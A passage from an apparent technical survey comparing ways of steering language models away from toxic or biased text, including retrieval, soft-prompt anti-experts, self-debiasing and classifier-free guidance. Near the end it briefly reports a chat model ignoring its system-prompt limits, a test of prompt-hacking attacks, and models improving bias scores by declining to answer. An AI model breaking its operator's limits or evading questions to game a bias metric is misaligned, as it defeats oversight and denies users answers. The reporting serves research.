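On the 10,000 prompts from 2021, Goodtriever nearly matched DExperts, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.22 compared with 0.21 and almost identical perplexity. It needs one language model instead of three, and Pozzobon and colleagues measured 43% less generation time. New examples take effect as soon as they are added to the collection, and deleting them removes their influence. In the five-subject test, where its toxic collection grew one subject at a time, Goodtriever scored 0.40, better than the anti-expert tuned on the subjects in the same sequence and slightly worse than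 the one tuned on all of them together.

Small collections reduced toxicity too. On a sample of 100 prompts, no combination of sizes gave an average maximum toxicity above 0.26, even with only 10,000 toxic tokens. But small collections made the text worse. With fewer than 500,000 toxic tokens, the output became noticeably less varied. With 10 million toxic tokens, perplexity rose from 29 to 98 when the harmless collection shrank from 40 million tokens to 500,000. So balance between the two collections matters more for retrieval than it seems to for trained experts.

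In one extreme case, when Goodtriever retrieved 1,024 toxic neighbors but only one harmless neighbor, perplexity rose to about 2,000. A single neighbor puts all the probability on one token, whether or not that token fits the sentence. A fine-tuned model gives every token some probability even after very little training, so it shouldn't fail this way.

Pozzobon and colleagues also tested whether people need to label the text. They cut the collections to about 600,000 toxic and 900,000 harmless tokens and used Perspective API to sort the comments. Average maximum toxicity was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for collections of similar size labeled by people. Automatic labels evidently work, but the comparison favors them because Perspective also scored the output.

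Goodtriever also reduced toxicity in larger models, from 0.38 to 0.23 for Pythia 6.9B and from 0.45 to 0.31 for OPT-6.7B. OPT needed a lower α, 0.5 instead of 2, to produce satisfactory text, another sign that a strength chosen for one model may not suit a different one.

### A soft prompt as the anti-expert

DetoxiGen, which Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, keeps a trained anti-expert but trains far fewer parameters. The anti-expert is the base model with 100 "virtual tokens", trainable vectors that don't correspond to real words, in front of the input. Niu and colleagues froze the model's own weights and trained these vectors on the toxic comments from Jigsaw's competition until the model tended to continue text in the same style. For GPT-2 Large, this means training 128,000 parameters instead of 774 million.

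DetoxiGen has no expert, so it needs no harmless examples. Like the anti-only variant, it compares the anti-expert with the base model, but it subtracts probabilities instead of logits. After nucleus truncation, each token's new weight is

P + α(P − P⁻)

with α = 5. DetoxiGen sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. In the earlier example, the base model gave "his", "her" and "a" probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the anti-expert gave them 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The new weights are 0.80, −0.60 and 0.80, so "her" disappears and the other two get 50% each.

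This arithmetic suppresses tokens more harshly than the DExperts formula but boosts them more gently. At α = 5, it removes any token to which the anti-expert gives more than 1.2 times the base model's probability. It can raise a token's weight by at most a factor of six before rescaling, whereas a ratio of probabilities has no upper limit. This cap may help explain why DetoxiGen's perplexity was only 27.54, compared with 52.02 for the anti-only variant. Niu and colleagues say that probabilities worked better than logits in their initial experiments, but give no figures.

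They report an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 for DetoxiGen and 0.314 for DExperts, and conclude that DetoxiGen is far better than earlier methods. The comparison isn't reliable, because the scores for the earlier methods were published in 2021, before the changes to Perspective that Pozzobon and colleagues documented. It is better to compare DetoxiGen with its own unsteered baseline. On 1,000 validation prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.400 to 0.115, a drop of 71%. DExperts achieved a 75% drop in 2021. DetoxiGen therefore seems to be about as effective as DExperts, which is still a good result for such a small anti-expert.

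Niu and colleagues also paired base models and anti-experts of different sizes, and here size had a large effect. The table shows toxicity probability on the validation prompts.

| Base model | Unsteered | Small anti-expert | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.413 | 0.119 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.413 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 0.175 |
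| GPT-2 XL | 0.432 | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.177 | 0.124 |

Toxicity was always lowest when the anti-expert was built on the base model. For GPT-2 Large, a small anti-expert left nearly twice as much toxicity as a large one. A mismatch in size could also reduce fluency. GPT-2 Small's perplexity rose from 49.90 to 60.46 with an anti-expert of its own size, and to 91.02 with an XL anti-expert.

This seems to contradict the DExperts results, in which small experts steered a large base model well. The difference is probably that DExperts uses an expert and an anti-expert of the same size, so the ways a small model's predictions differ from a large one's appear in both and cancel. DetoxiGen subtracts the anti-expert directly from the base model, so every difference due to size affects the steering. If this is right, the expert and anti-expert need to match each other in size but don't need to match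 the base model. Pairs of 7-billion-parameter models have since steered a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by adding a matching expert to DetoxiGen.

With Llama 2, a size mismatch between the anti-expert and the base model did less harm. The 70-billion-parameter model had the same toxicity probability, 0.157, with a 7-billion-parameter anti-expert as with a 70-billion-parameter one, although its perplexity was higher with the smaller anti-expert (29.68 against 26.55).

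### Counting words

An and colleagues replaced both experts with a table of word statistics. Their method, SWAI, scores each token by how typical it is of the desired class of text, with an adjustment to keep rare tokens from scoring highly by chance. At every step, it takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by about 4.5.

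The test asked for both toxic and non-toxic text, with GPT-4o as the judge. SWAI's output matched the requested class 78.3% of the time and DExperts' 76.9%, a gap too small to mean anything. The accuracies for DExperts across the study are all multiples of 1/77 or 1/78, so the researchers apparently tested it on fewer than 80 texts per task. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWAI controlled politeness better than DExperts, 77.2% to 68.8%, but its perplexity was higher, 25.92 to 15.62.

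Like the fixed bonus that Gehman and colleagues tried, the table ignores context, so "black" gets the same score in an insult and in a description of a car.

### Other languages

Most languages have far less labeled toxic text than English. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts and Goodtriever in nine languages, using mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. To fill the gaps, they machine-translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless English comments into the other languages. They report how much each method lowered average maximum toxicity relative to the unsteered model, because Perspective's scores aren't comparable across languages.

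In six well-resourced languages, DExperts reduced toxicity by 28% and Goodtriever by 38% when they used comments originally written in each language. Translated comments were a workable substitute, with slightly larger reductions of 32% and 44%, even though translation usually lowered the comments' toxicity scores. The researchers suspect that this advantage is partly an artifact, since much of Perspective's own training data was translated from English.

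When every language received translations of the same comments, DExperts reduced toxicity by only about 12% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which have less training text, compared with 31% for Goodtriever. With different comments for each language, the reduction for DExperts rose to 43%, although the number of comments per language stayed the same. In the well-resourced languages it hardly changed, from 36% to 38%, while Goodtriever's fell from 43% to 38%.

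This is probably because a fine-tuned model can apply what it learns in one language to another, so different comments in each language give it many more distinct examples of abuse. Retrieval mostly can't share examples across languages. Trained experts can therefore benefit more from varied comments than from translations of the same ones.

When trained on small collections, DExperts also needed a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the 2021 value, to keep text quality from dropping, and the lower rate slightly weakened its effect. Its results depended more than Goodtriever's on the order in which the researchers added the languages.

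## Self-debiasing: an anti-expert made from a prompt

DetoxiGen needs toxic comments to train its short prefix. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) had shown three years earlier that an ordinary sentence can serve a similar purpose. The method runs the base model a second time with a description of the unwanted text before the input, such as "The following text contains a threat:", and penalizes the words that this description makes more likely. The prompted model acts as the anti-expert, so the method needs no training text or second set of weights. It more than halved the rate of offensive continuations from GPT-2 XL, although DExperts achieved a much larger reduction in a later direct comparison.

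### Asking a model about a text

The method can only work if the model has already learned what a threat or an insult is. Schick and colleagues tested this first, with a procedure they call self-diagnosis. They gave a model a text in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(attribute) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

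If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the score is 75%.

Schick and colleagues took the texts from GPT-2's output in RealToxicityPrompts and tested six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each attribute, they used the 10,000 texts that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest, and counted how often the model's answer agreed with Perspective. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 72.7% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 87.3% for the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

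Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary text, because the test set contains only the texts with the highest and lowest scores, which leaves out most borderline cases. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" greatly reduced it for almost every model, and the smaller models did no better than chance when the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it.

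Schick and colleagues apply this ability at every word, while the model is still generating text. They do this because checking finished texts and discarding the bad ones wastes computation, and it fails when nearly all of the model's output is bad.

### Penalizing the words that the prompt favors

Each step of self-debiasing works as follows:

1. The base model reads the text so far and gives every token a probability P.
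2. The same model reads the text again with the description of unwanted text in front of it, which gives every token a second probability, P⁻.
3. The program computes the difference Δ = P − P⁻ for each token.
4. If Δ is zero or positive, the token keeps its weight. If Δ is negative, the program multiplies P by e^(λΔ), or by 0.01 if that is larger.
5. The program rescales the results to sum to one.

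The constant λ sets the strength of the debiasing. In the earlier example with "his", "her" and "a", only "her" has a negative difference, 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. At λ = 10, its factor is e⁻², or 0.14, and after rescaling, the three words have probabilities of 46%, 8% and 46%.

Banning every word with a negative difference would be simpler, but perplexity would be infinite if the correct next word in a test text had a probability of zero, and nobody could use it to measure how much the method harms the model. The floor of 0.01 prevents the same problem, because without it some factors were so small that the computer rounded the resulting probability to zero.

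To steer away from several attributes at once, the program runs the model once with each attribute's description and uses the smallest Δ for each candidate token. If a token's Δ is −0.02 under the description of a threat and −0.15 under that of sexual language, the penalty is based on −0.15, so one description is enough to penalize a token. With six attributes, the model runs seven times for each token it generates, including one run without a description.

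### Differences compared with ratios

DExperts uses the ratio of two probabilities, while self-debiasing uses their difference. The two methods can therefore differ greatly in which word they penalize more. The table shows invented probabilities for a common word and a rare slur. The last column gives the factor that the anti-only variant of DExperts would apply at α = 1.

| | P | P⁻ | Δ | Factor at λ = 10 | Factor at λ = 100 | P/P⁻ |
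|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Rare slur | 0.001 | 0.02 | −0.019 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The description makes the slur 20 times as likely and the common word less than twice as likely, so the slur is much better evidence of unwanted text. The ratio of the two probabilities reflects this, but their difference is smaller for the slur, because a word that is unlikely under both prompts can't have a large difference. At λ = 10, the slur keeps 83% of its weight. Raising λ to 100 cuts that to 15%, but then any word whose probability rises by 4.6 percentage points or more gets the maximum penalty, a hundredfold reduction. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their method often filters out harmless words.

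The difference rule also has the advantage that its factor never exceeds one, so the method can't promote a nonsensical token merely because the anti-expert assigns it an even lower probability than the base model does. DExperts relies on nucleus truncation to prevent this. Self-debiasing also leaves the relative probabilities of any two unpenalized words unchanged, whereas the anti-only variant changes the weight of almost every word.

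### Results on toxic prompts

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to make language models write highly toxic text. The model wrote one 20-token continuation per prompt with beam search, while self-debiasing steered it away from all six attributes. The table shows the share of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, for toxicity alone and averaged over the six attributes.

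| Method | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Single keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not measured |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

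At λ = 10 the average rate fell by 27% with almost no increase in perplexity. At λ = 100 it fell by 55%, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Unlike in the DExperts experiments, perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts existing Wikipedia text. The rise therefore means that the model predicts harmless text less well, but it doesn't directly measure the fluency of the model's output.

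Replacing the descriptions with keywords such as "rude" or "violent" weakened the method, so GPT-2 XL evidently makes some use of the longer wording. Self-debiasing also gives further reductions when added to other methods. At λ = 10, it lowered the average rate from 27.2% to 22.2% when added to the list of banned words, and from 32.8% to 25.0% when added to DAPT.

Three crowdworkers judged each continuation for 100 of the prompts, with λ = 100 for the steered texts. They found each of the six attributes in an average of 25.2% of the unsteered texts and 12.7% of the steered ones. Perspective's figures for the same texts were much higher, 43.8% and 19.7%, but the relative reduction was similar. The workers rated 87.0% of the steered continuations as fluent, compared with 83.3% of the unsteered ones, so their ratings don't show the damage that the perplexity figures suggest.

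The method still failed on some prompts. One quoted a police report in which a man curses at a mother. Unsteered GPT-2 XL continued it by repeating a death threat three times, and self-debiasing at λ = 10 produced the same continuation. This is probably because the opening already makes a threat almost certain, so announcing one in advance adds little to the probability of threatening words, and the penalty depends on that increase. If so, an anti-expert defined by a prompt is least effective when the preceding text is most explicit.

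### Stereotypes

Perspective doesn't measure most social biases, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a few words. One sentence expresses a stereotype, and the other applies the same statement to a different group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood, and 50% is ideal. They tested two sizes of BERT and one of RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Their prefix was a statement that the following text discriminates against people because of their gender, religion or another characteristic.

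At λ = 50, the overall score fell from 60.5% to 56.8% for the smaller BERT, from 59.7% to 56.4% for the larger one, and from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa. But some categories got worse:

| Category | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | BERT-base | 67.9% | 77.4% |
| Sexual orientation | BERT-large | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| Sexual orientation | RoBERTa-large | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Disability | BERT-base | 61.7% | 66.7% |
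| Age | BERT-large | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Occupation | BERT-base | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Schick and colleagues suggest that the prefix is poorly suited to some pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says you can't trust gay men and the second says you can't trust straight men. Both discriminate because of sexual orientation, so the prefix may raise the probability of both, and penalizing them doesn't necessarily favor the less stereotyped one. Chance could also explain the result. The percentages for sexual orientation are consistent with a set of 84 pairs, and in a set that size the largest increase is only eight pairs.

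*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) is the most thorough independent test. It compares five techniques on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. It uses CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in which a model completes a sentence such as "our housekeeper is" with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or a meaningless word. The table shows how often the small GPT-2 preferred the stereotype.

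| Bias | StereoSet, before | StereoSet, after | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.7% | 60.8% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| Race | 58.9% | 57.3% | 59.7% | 53.3% |
| Religion | 63.3% | 60.5% | 62.9% | 58.1% |

Meade and colleagues judged self-debiasing the strongest of the five because its improvements, though mostly small, were the most consistent. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so the drop of 4.8 points in the table comes from five pairs. Another method, SentenceDebias, which removes the direction associated with a bias from a model's internal representations, brought GPT-2's StereoSet scores closer to 50% for all three biases. But for gender it raised perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5, while self-debiasing raised it only to 31.9.

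This difference matters because a model that chose words at random would score a perfect 50% on both tests. ALBERT was the main exception to the pattern. On gender, self-debiasing moved its scores further from the ideal 50% on both tests, from 59.9% to 61.5% on StereoSet and from 48.1% to 45.0% on CrowS-Pairs. Neither benchmark has the model write text, so these results don't show whether self-debiasing makes a model's own output less stereotyped.

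### A polite prefix works too

If self-debiasing works because the model understands the description, reversing the description should reverse the effect. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Large with 1,200 highly toxic prompts and λ = 100, replacing each description first with its opposite, such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", then with random letters, and finally with a single space.

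| Prefix | Average of six attributes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 22.2% | |
| Original descriptions | 9.7% | 56% |
| Opposite descriptions | 13.0% | 42% |
| Random letters | 15.8% | 29% |
| A space | 19.0% | 14.5% |

Surprisingly, penalizing politeness made the text much less offensive. *RSA-Control* (Wang and Demberg, 2024) reports a result that helps explain why. When the same kind of prompts began with a sentence announcing polite and respectful language, without any special decoding, GPT-2 Large's average attribute rate rose from 22.2% to 25.1%. In GPT-2's training data, passages introduced as clean may often have been ones that someone could find offensive. If so, a polite prefix acts as a weak anti-expert for toxic text, which would explain why penalizing the words it favors reduces toxicity.

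The effect of random letters probably comes from the difference rule. Any prefix changes the probabilities slightly, and the same relative change produces a much larger difference for a likely word than for an unlikely one. At λ = 100, a word that rises from 0.60 to 0.66 gets the maximum penalty, while one that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 keeps 90% of its weight. A random prefix therefore tends to suppress the most likely words, which often lead to offensive text on prompts selected because models usually continue them offensively. Using the smallest difference among six random strings gives each word six chances of being penalized, which may be why random letters had a larger effect than spaces.

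The original descriptions still worked best, so their meaning contributes. But a meaningless prefix achieved about half the reduction they did, which suggests that much of the benefit at high strength comes from disrupting GPT-2's first choices. A method based on ratios should be less prone to this disruption, because equal relative changes have equal effects whether a word is common or rare. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with such a method.

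### Prompts against trained experts

Wang and Demberg also compared self-debiasing with DExperts. They used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 highly toxic prompts, with one 20-token continuation for each prompt. They measured the perplexity of the continuations with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 51.9% | 22.2% | 27.48 |
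| DAPT | 35.0% | 14.6% | 24.42 |
| Self-debiasing | 27.8% | 11.1% | 39.27 |
| RSA-Control, stronger setting | 22.0% | 8.8% | 42.53 |
| DExperts | 9.8% | 4.1% | 40.54 |
| GeDi | 8.2% | 3.5% | 50.53 |

At nearly the same perplexity, DExperts produced just over a third as many offensive continuations as self-debiasing. This is also evidence that DExperts works on openly toxic prompts, which its main 2021 test excluded. The scoring favors DExperts somewhat, because Jigsaw supplied both the comments used to train it and Perspective, the tool that scored the continuations. But the gap is probably too large for this bias to explain fully.

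RSA-Control, Wang and Demberg's own method, also uses only prompts. It runs the small GPT-2 with six descriptions of unwanted text and one of polite text, and uses the outputs to compute the probability that the text so far is polite, much as GeDi does with its trained model. It then favors tokens that raise this probability, and steers harder at steps where the basic strength has had little effect. It did slightly better than self-debiasing and clearly better than DAPT, but much worse than DExperts and GeDi.

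For 50 prompts, three human annotators judged 67% of GPT-2's continuations toxic, compared with 39% for self-debiasing and 28% for RSA-Control. They rated coherence at 4.41 out of 5 for self-debiasing and 4.73 for unsteered GPT-2. Wang and Demberg expect some loss of coherence, since a harmless continuation of a very toxic prompt usually has to change the subject. The evidence is mixed, though, because crowdworkers in the 2021 study found the steered text slightly more coherent.

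Part of the gap between prompts and trained experts may come from using differences rather than ratios. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) combines a prompt-defined anti-expert with ratios. Its rule multiplies each base probability by P/P⁻, the anti-only formula with α = 1. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, this lowered the average toxicity score of OPT-6.7B from 0.375 to 0.299. Human judges rated 43.8% of its continuations toxic, down from 56.0%.

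Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two rules on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. With Llama-2-13b, average toxicity was 0.288 without steering, 0.251 with self-debiasing and 0.208 with PREADD. PREADD also had lower perplexity than self-debiasing (12.73 against 15.52) and reduced toxicity more on Pythia-12b and MPT-7b. However, they ran self-debiasing only at λ = 10, the weakest of the three settings in the original study, so they didn't show that ratios work better than differences when each is used at its best strength. Their own union operator keeps the one-sided penalty of self-debiasing but applies it to ratios, and it lowered toxicity to between 0.186 and 0.201 on Llama-2-13b.

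### Why not ask for harmless text?

Schick and colleagues gave three reasons for running a model twice and penalizing the difference, though it would be easier to tell the model to write something inoffensive. A direct request often needs a negation, such as "does not contain a threat", which the language models of the time handled badly. The indirect method also extends easily to several attributes. Their main reason was that a direct request changes the probability of every word. A sentence introduced as "not racist" is probably connected with race in some way, because people don't introduce unrelated remarks like that. A model that has learned from human writing will therefore move towards the subject it should avoid.

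Later experiments support the view that telling a model to avoid toxicity or bias can backfire if the model was trained only to predict text. When Pei and colleagues told OPT-6.7B that the following text was not toxic, its average toxicity score rose from 0.375 to 0.441 on toxic prompts and from 0.152 to 0.200 on randomly chosen ones. Gender bias also rose. They measured it as how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5, averaged over 40 occupations. The bias was 0.201 for the unsteered model, 0.254 when the prompt ruled out stereotypes, and 0.157 when the method subtracted a prompt that called for them. Negation can't fully explain these results, because Wang and Demberg's request for polite language contained no negation and still made GPT-2 more offensive.

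Models trained further to follow instructions behave differently. Morabito and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on. Its average attribute rate on the toxic prompts fell from 11.9% to 7.2%. The rate rose to 32.6% when they asked for the opposite, and was 13.4% when they replaced the request with random letters, so the model was clearly responding to the meaning of the words. GPT-2 did not show this reversal when given the same requests.

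Instructions alone can also produce most of the change in other attributes. Wang and Demberg asked Llama-2-7b-chat to summarize news articles for a primary-school student. The summaries' reading-ease score rose from 53.6 to 76.1, and adding RSA-Control raised it only to 79.6. Making summaries more formal was harder. Asking for text suited to a college professor lowered the score by just 1.8 points, and RSA-Control lowered it by another 2.9, so comparing prompts can still help where an instruction has little effect.

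As instructions became more effective, the name "self-debiasing" came to be used for methods that rely on instructions alone. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) reduces stereotypes by changing the prompt, without changing the decoding. The objection that a direct request affects too much still partly applies. *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (2024) tested such prompts on questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give too little information for an answer, so a neutral reply is correct, while others state the answer plainly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rarely got the second kind wrong by default, but asking them to avoid bias sharply reduced their accuracy on those questions for most groups. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with Llama 3 and Mistral models,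 whose bias scores improved largely because they avoided answering.

A narrower request can avoid this. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), models judged the quality of answers, a task in which evasion earns no credit. When the prompt named and described the bias to avoid, the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B rose from 51.0% to 74.8% on cases designed to trigger undue deference to authority. On cases that can bias a judge toward the longer answer, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6% when the model first criticized its own verdict for that bias and then judged again. This second procedure resembles self-diagnosis, but it runs after the model has written its verdict and doesn't need access to word probabilities.

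## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Classifier-free guidance came to language models from image generation. Like self-debiasing, it runs one model with two prompts, but it subtracts logits. It uses the same formula as the anti-only variant of DExperts. Researchers have used it to make chatbots follow their instructions, to reduce toxicity and to make chat models refuse harmful requests. It helped in all three cases, but it added little once further training had taught a model the same behavior. Too much guidance also damages the text.

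### From images to text

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, a separate classifier nudges each step towards images that fit a requested label. According to *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), this trades some variety for images that look better and fit their label more closely. If x is an image and c the label, the images come approximately from

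P(x) · P(c|x)^γ, rescaled

where P(c|x) is the classifier's probability that image x fits label c. With γ = 0 the label has no effect. With γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the ordinary distribution of images with that label. Values above 1 exaggerate the label.

Classifier-free guidance, which *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) credits to Ho and Salimans (2022), replaces the classifier with the ratio of P(x|c) to P(x), both estimated by one generator. Developers have to train an image generator to estimate both by withholding the descriptions of some training images. A language model needs no extra training, since it can continue a text with or without a prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues therefore applied the method to existing language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*.

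### The anti-only rule with two prompts

For a text w and a prompt c, the target is again P(w) · P(c|w)^γ. Bayes' theorem makes P(c|w) proportional to P(w|c) / P(w), so the target becomes P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1). Its logarithm is

γ · log P(w|c) − (γ − 1) · log P(w)

This is the anti-only rule, (1 + α)z − αz⁻, with γ = 1 + α and the unprompted model as the anti-expert. A guidance strength of γ = 3 therefore corresponds to α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity. The derivation holds for whole texts, but in practice the program rescales at every token, so guidance has the same flaw as DExperts in the waiter example.

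The second run can also have a prompt of its own. Users of image generators often enter a negative prompt such as "low resolution" or "bad anatomy", and the rule becomes

γ · log P(with prompt) − (γ − 1) · log P(with negative prompt)

The ratio of the two probabilities is now proportional to the odds that the text goes with the prompt rather than the negative prompt. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities in DExperts works the same way.

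In an invented example, a chatbot's usual prompt asks for an appropriate response, and a developer changes it to ask for a sad one. The usual prompt serves as the negative prompt. The table shows probabilities for the first word of the reply.

| | Sadly | The | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt (negative) | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Edited prompt, γ = 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Guidance, γ = 1.5 | 34.9% | 43.7% | 21.4% |
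| Guidance, γ = 3 | 83.5% | 13.0% | 3.5% |

The edit makes "Sadly" four times as likely, but "The" remains the most likely first word. At γ = 3, "Sadly" is by far the most likely.

Like the descriptions in self-debiasing, a negative prompt names the unwanted text, so the model doesn't have to obey an instruction to avoid it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes how often such instructions fail, as when a model answers "Paris" after being told not to. Failed instructions lower the probability of the forbidden word much less than successful ones, or not at all.

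In DExperts, Liu and colleagues chose the anti-expert's training text, so they knew what it had learned to imitate. Classifier-free guidance uses one model with two prompts, so what it subtracts depends on how the negative prompt changes the model's output. If that prompt has little effect, guidance still exaggerates the positive prompt, but it doesn't steer away from the unwanted text in particular. If the prompt has the wrong effect, guidance steers away from the wrong thing. But because both runs use the same weights, guidance is less likely than DExperts to suppress a harmless word such as "article" because it was common in the anti-expert's training text.

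To check what a negative prompt subtracts, developers can rank the vocabulary by the difference between the two runs. Sanchez and colleagues did this for "The dragon flew over Paris, France", with an empty negative prompt. Guidance favored words such as "dragon" and "Cathedral" and disfavored "Queensland" and "1913". The two ends of the ranking also contained fragments such as "ukong" and "soDeliveryDate", which illustrates why these methods need truncation.

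### A chatbot that follows its instructions

Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts as a way to make GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, follow its system prompt. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. The negative prompt was the default system prompt, and the positive prompt was an edited version of it.

They wrote 25 system prompts and 46 user prompts and sampled 1,740 combinations, which must include repeats because only 1,150 different pairs are possible. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one reply without guidance and one with γ set to a random whole number from 1 to 6. In a blind comparison, 71 volunteers cast 611 votes on which reply better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's prompt.

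At γ = 3, the volunteers preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's prompt, so guidance apparently did not reduce relevance. At γ = 4 and above, the guided replies became less relevant. If the votes were split about equally among the six strengths, each strength had roughly 100, and chance could move a figure of 75% by about eight points either way. The preference for guidance is therefore clear, but the best strength might not be exactly 3.

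In one published example, the system prompt called for enthusiasm and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The chatbot wrote a neutral summary without guidance, but with γ = 5 it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

### What strong guidance costs

Guidance narrows the choice of words. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B's next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7 on 32,902 examples. Only about half of the tokens in the 90% nucleus were the same with and without guidance, so it does more than boost tokens that were already likely.

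The narrower choice hurts tasks that benefit from variety. The table shows results for CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one attempt passes its tests.

| γ | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
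| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

Weak guidance slightly improved results on the first attempt, but every level of guidance made results worse with 100 attempts. Some tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance became impossible with it.

When models reasoned step by step through math problems, classifier-free guidance increased the share of responses that ended in a usable answer. Accuracy rose at low guidance strengths but fell at high ones, because the reasoning got worse.

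Short question-answering tasks gave mixed results at γ = 1.5. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of the much larger PaLM-540B. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Sanchez and colleagues mention only two benchmarks as exceptions to the general improvement, but all four sizes of LLaMA also did worse on two others, TriviaQA and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

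### System prompts in later chat models

A system prompt often sets limits as well as a tone. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well chat models follow these limits. In one case, the system prompt restricts an assistant to writing sales emails, and the user requests an email asking Apple's chief executive for help canceling a subscription. The assistant should decline, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email.

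They applied guidance to this model, usually leaving the system prompt out of the second run. Their plausibility threshold excluded any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The cutoff is therefore 6% when the top token has a probability of 60%, but falls to 0.5% when probability is spread more widely and the top token has only 5%. The threshold brought modest gains.

The table shows the percentage of cases passed. The last two columns give results for a version of the model that Mu and colleagues trained further, first on good replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

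| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Trained further, γ = 1 | Trained further, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Attacks from a prompt-hacking game | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Precise, checkable instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Games and security tasks with rules | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

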